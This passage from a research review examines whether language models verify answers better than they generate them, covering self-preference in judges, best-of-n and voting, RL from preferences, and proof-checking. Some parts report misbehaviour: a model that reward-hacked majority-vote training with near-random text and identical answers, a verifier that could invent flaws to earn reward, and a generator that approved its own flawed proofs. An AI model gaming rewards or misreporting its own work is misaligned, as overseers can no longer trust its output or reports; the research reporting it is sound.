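This result should not occur if the verifier is independent. It is compatible with Roytburg and colleagues' finding, since both studies compare how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats other models' wrong answers, and both find that a difference remains. The difference is larger and more consistent in the medical study, where the questions were also so hard that the models could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

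Jin and colleagues then checked whether the models favored their own answers regardless of correctness. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they found some preference for both. The preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference was 26 points for Gemma-4, 10 to 14 points for two other models, and close to zero or negative for the remaining three. So there is good evidence that models accept too many of their own errors, but weaker evidence that they favor their wrong answers more than their right ones.

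A verifier that answers the question again and accepts whatever matches would favour its own answers in both cases. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to start again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. In a separate analysis, only 8% of the new answers were right. Sun and colleagues' models, which solved mathematics problems before grading answers to them, behaved similarly.

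The two-readouts reading predicts this pattern. The separate-machinery reading fits it only in a weaker form. These models process the image with the same components whether they are answering or judging, so an early error in processing the image could affect both tasks even if the later mechanisms are separate.

Jin and colleagues could also make the judge's evidence less dependent on the first answer without changing the model. Their method, MirageCheck, has four steps:

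1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. If the answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would decide between them.
3. It answers that question from the image, with both earlier answers hidden.
4. It decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which came first.

MirageCheck accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 59% for the best alternative tested. Part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall, whether right or wrong. The averages imply that, compared with simply asking for a verdict, MirageCheck lowered the acceptance rate by about 33 percentage points for wrong answers but also by 22 points for right ones. The remaining benefit is modest, but it required no change to the model's weights. How much a model's verdicts depend on its own answers is therefore partly determined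 by what it is asked when it checks.

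## Sampling many answers and picking one

A verifier can also choose among many answers to the same question. A model that recognises right answers more reliably than it writes them can become more accurate just by writing more answers to choose from. Two research groups have used this idea to predict where a verifier should help and where it shouldn't, and theirs are the strongest attempts so far to base predictions on the split between generating and verifying.

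### Best-of-n and majority vote

*Best-of-n* samples n answers to a question from a model and picks the one that a verifier scores highest. A *majority vote*, also called self-consistency, picks the most common of the n answers without a verifier.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and someone samples 20 answers. The chance that all 20 are wrong is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the samples include a right answer in 88% of cases. Suppose also that a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the person picks one of the accepted answers at random. On average, the verifier accepts 1.8 of the 2 right answers and 1.8 of the 18 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only half the time. In 2% of cases the verifier accepts nothing, so the overall success rate is about 49%.

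With 100 samples, a right answer is almost certain to be among them, but the success rate only rises to 50%. A stricter verifier helps much more. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the success rate with 20 samples would be 80%. A verifier that shares the generator's errors will accept more wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers studying self-improvement often assume that models verify better than they generate. Stroebl and colleagues showed that this assumption is fragile when the verifier is imperfect.

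The result of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If they are all different, a right answer that appears twice in 20 samples will win. But if one wrong answer makes up 20% of the samples, it will usually beat a right answer that makes up 10%, and drawing more samples makes this more likely.

A perfect verifier would pick a right answer in all of the 88% of cases that include one. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, is close to a perfect verifier for formal mathematics. If a model writes a thousand proofs and Lean accepts one, this shows that the model can produce a correct proof, but not that it could have recognised the proof as correct itself. The same method would work, given enough time, with a program that typed random symbols, so success with an outside checker is not evidence of a split inside the model.

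Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They trained a verifier with 1.5 billion weights to score solutions, then used it to choose among 32 answers from a reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

| How the answer was chosen | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Science (GPQA) |
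|---|---|---|---|
| A single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by the verifier's scores | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

Best-of-n did worse than the vote in mathematics because, among many samples, a few wrong solutions are likely to get very high scores. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer, so one overrated solution can't win alone. The weighted vote beat the plain vote on every test, so the verifier added information that the answer frequencies did not contain.

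A majority vote can be seen as a form of verification that uses only the generator, because an answer's share of the samples estimates the probability the model gives it. To show that a model has a verifier of its own, researchers would therefore have to show that using its verdicts on the answers gives better results than majority voting alone. Montgomery and colleagues' weighted vote doesn't show this, because its verifier was a different model trained on labelled solutions.

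### What models gain by filtering their own answers

Song and colleagues, who had models filter their own answers, give the gap a formal definition that also covers pairs of different models. For a generator f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = (accuracy of f's answers after g filters them) − (accuracy of all f's answers).

They also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain and then averages over the questions. For example, if filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the relative gap is 10/40, or 0.25.

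With some verification methods, such as having the model reason and then give a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute. They found no such trend in the absolute gap.

If this pattern holds, it predicts how much a larger model would gain from checking its own answers. But the relative gap can grow even when verifying does not improve. The table shows this for a verifier that always accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, assuming all questions are equally difficult.

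| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.005 |
| 20% | 27% | 7 points | 0.09 |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points | 0.29 |

Between the last two rows, the relative gap triples only because the generator is better. Larger models are usually better generators, so this could explain at least some of the trend.

Song and colleagues' experiments with mixed pairs of models are more convincing. When the generator was fixed, larger verifiers produced larger gaps, so verifying does seem to improve with size. The gaps shrank when a larger generator was paired with the same verifier, probably because larger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot.

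They also tested whether the gap depends on the task, as the task asymmetry reading implies. They expected almost no gap on trivia, because a model has either learned a fact or hasn't. As predicted, filtering gained less than one percentage point in all four sizes of Qwen-2, up to 72 billion weights.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, since checking is easier than solving. On small four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, but it didn't help the three smaller models. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but not Sudoku. They acknowledge that this explanation is mostly after the fact.

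Two other facts make the small models' failure weak evidence. First, they solved at most 2% of the puzzles, and even a useful verifier can add little when right answers are so rare, as the first row of the table shows. Second, the theory about Sudoku concerns how the work grows with the size of the grid. Only 288 completed four-by-four grids exist, so the theory gives little reason to expect a large gap at this size.

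Another result counts against the idea that a model contains a single verifier. When Song and colleagues asked the same model for verdicts in different ways, the verdicts correlated only weakly. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points separately and by 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Some of this extra gain may come from using three verdicts per answer instead of one.

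Finally, they trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The models' accuracy rose, but large sets of samples became less likely to include a right answer. Training had made the answers less varied, perhaps because the models rejected rare but right answers.

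In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model using the majority vote in place of a verdict on each answer. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and every solution that agreed with the most common answer earned a reward. At first, the model improved about as fast as one rewarded for matching the true answers. On one set of problems, however, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question, which earned the full reward because identical answers always agree. A vote can therefore guide training only while the most common answers tend to be right.

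### Why reinforcement learning might need an easier verifier

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the gap to explain a puzzle about training. Developers often improve models with pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They can do this in two ways:

- **Direct training.** They train the generator on the pairs, as DPO does.
- **Training through a verifier.** They first train a verifier to predict which answer people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the generator write answers that the verifier scores highly.

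Using a verifier usually works better. This is odd, because the verifier learns only from the same pairs, and no human judges the new answers that the generator writes for it to score.

The mathematics makes the puzzle sharper. The verifier gives each answer a score r, and the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A generator also implies a score for every answer, namely the logarithm of the probability that it writes that answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the verifier can represent exactly the same scores as the generator, and training finds the best solution each time, both routes lead to the same generator.

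In practice, training through a verifier worked better than training without one when Swamy and colleagues taught models to write summaries. Both routes used the same starting model, preference pairs and training method. With GPT-4o as the judge, the verifier route won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether training used all of the pairs or only a fraction.

Their explanation is that a good verifier of summaries is simpler than a good generator, and that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the generators that would be best according to some simple verifier, while direct training has to search all possible generators. If this is right, reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear when there are enough pairs to determine the best generator directly.

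They also tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of texts to summarise made almost no difference, which is evidence against extra samples helping by themselves. The advantage remained when all the pairs came from a single model, which suggests it doesn't depend on verifiers being better at learning from varied data. A verifier much smaller than the generator also chose among sampled summaries about as well as one of the same size, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

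The most important tests used tasks where judging should not be simpler than writing:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing two words takes hardly any planning, so it should be about as simple as judging them. The verifier route improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** The score was ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a summary written by a person. A perfect verifier would have to know the person's summary, and a generator that knew it could simply copy it. The verifier route gave no improvement, although more direct training still raised the score slightly.

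The advantage disappeared when Swamy and colleagues had predicted it would. This is a much better test than finding a gap and then calling it a difference between generating and verifying. But the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A verifier can't guess exactly how a person summarised a text it hasn't seen, so its scores were probably poor, and under almost any theory, training with poor scores won't help. The two-word result avoids this problem, but its preferences came from GPT-4o instead of people.

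The experiments support the task asymmetry reading, if "easier" means easier to learn from examples. They don't show that one model contains two parts, because the verifier was a separate copy of the network with its own training. One comparison does suggest that the readout method matters. Swamy and colleagues trained one verifier to score a whole answer through an added output layer, and another to score it by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Both started from the same model and trained on the same pairs, but the verifier with the added layer predicted new preferences better.

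### When checking is worth the cost

If checking is easier than producing, it should also be cheap. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared best-of-n with majority voting when both could use the same amount of computation. Their verifiers were language models that wrote out their reasoning before each verdict. For S solutions with V checks each, the cost is

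S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained verifiers wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions, so solving a problem once and checking the solution 32 times cost as much as writing 65 solutions.

A Llama model with 8 billion weights and a trained verifier needed a quarter as many solutions to match voting, but this comparison leaves out the compute used for checking. When that compute was included, voting did better on most budgets.

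| Generator and test | Verifier | Computation needed to match the vote | Best reported gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8 times as much | 3.8%, with 128 times as much |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64 times as much | 5.4%, with 512 times as much |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Same model, prompted | 4 times as much | 1.7%, with 64 times as much |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Same model, prompted | 4 times as much | 2.5%, with 16 times as much |

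The vote stopped improving after about 128 solutions, and checking became worthwhile only after that point. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is more likely to be rare. On AIME 2024, the trained Llama verifier nearly doubled the accuracy of the vote, but with 256 times the computation.

These results suggest that, for most of these problems, the generator's answers already contain most of the information its verdicts could add. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that verdicts add something more, because the same model generated and verified the answers without special training. But the MATH test had only 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems. The trained verifiers learned from checks that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the reference solutions, so some of their advantage may have come from GPT-4o.

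In web research, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested models with search tools in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. They used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. In one, the model must identify a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book and whose fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. Finding the game could take dozens of searches, but checking a suggested one takes only a few. On average, the model GLM-4.5 used the search tool 75 times to find an answer and 18 times to check one. But on GAIA, an easier set of questions, the model K2 used it 6.2 times to find an answer and 5.8 times to check one.

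In a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts for 67% of them, but the majority vote chose it for only 41%. With eight attempts, the vote was right 36% of the time. Increasing the attempts from eight to 32 took about 560 more uses of the search tool and raised the vote's accuracy by five points. Checking the eight existing answers and weighting the vote by the results took only about 100 more uses and raised accuracy by nine points.

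The verifier was the same model with the same tools but different instructions. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the task, since each question lists conditions that the verifier can look up separately. The verifier also collects new evidence from the web, so its success is only weak evidence of what the model could judge from its weights alone.

Solutions to hard math problems can't be divided into such easy checks. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. Leading models of 2025 had written the solutions, and a step counted as right only if it was correct and properly justified. Then 29 models judged the same steps. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 87%, GPT-4.1 scored 56%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%.

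The weaker models accepted almost every step. The models' ranking as verifiers roughly matched their ranking at solving difficult problems, which suggests that finding the mistakes in a proof takes much of the skill needed to write one. But general ability could produce the same ranking even if a model used different components for the two tasks.

Repeating a quick check helped less than using more reasoning. On a score that penalises accepting everything, gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 to 71 when it used more reasoning, while a vote among up to 16 of its quick verdicts hardly improved on a single one. A model that has missed a gap in an argument is likely to miss it again, so its repeated verdicts are far from independent.

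### Training one model to write and check proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier and a generator in turn. In their view, models had no useful gap between writing and judging proofs in ordinary language, since they often approved proofs with obvious flaws. The researchers therefore tried to create a gap:

1. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A model learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the size of its error.
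2. The model could earn this reward by predicting the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and made the reward depend on the result.
3. The generator started from the verifier's weights and learned to write proofs and assess them. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment made up the other 24%.
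4. The researchers combined both abilities in one model, which became the starting point for the next verifier. The generator's new proofs supplied harder examples, and in the last two rounds an automatic process labelled them without human help.

The final model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and used the criticisms to write better proofs, repeating the process for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

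This shows that generating and verifying don't need separate networks, but they may still use different components, because one set of weights can contain several circuits.

An earlier failure is more informative. Before the researchers rewarded self-assessment, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Each generator starts as a copy of a verifier, so training it to write proofs may have weakened its ability to judge them, which would be a dissociation. Or it may have kept the ability but not used it on a proof it had just written. Showing it the same proofs in a new conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

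The two abilities had to be combined again after each round, which also suggests that practice at one does not fully preserve the other. This is only weak evidence for separate machinery, since training on any skill can damage another. The results also don't show how much learning to verify improved the proofs, because there was no comparison with a generator that skipped that stage. Chen and colleagues found that practice at judging improved solving in smaller models.

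### Judging research proposals

Some judgments have no answer that anyone can check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, the researchers had agreed only 53% of the time.

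The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Nearly all the other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which were among the best at other tasks. The 60% could be partly luck, because if 20 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. Baig and colleagues say that having so few pairs makes it difficult to compare the models.

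Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the models had no equivalent of the experts' discussions. One also estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable used very little reasoning and no web search.

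Best-of-n needs a verifier that can tell good answers from bad ones. The models' verdicts in *TASTE* are so close to chance that a model that wrote several proposals and kept the one it rated highest would gain little, as judged by the experts. *TASTE* doesn't measure how well the models write proposals, so it can't show whether they have a generation-verification gap.
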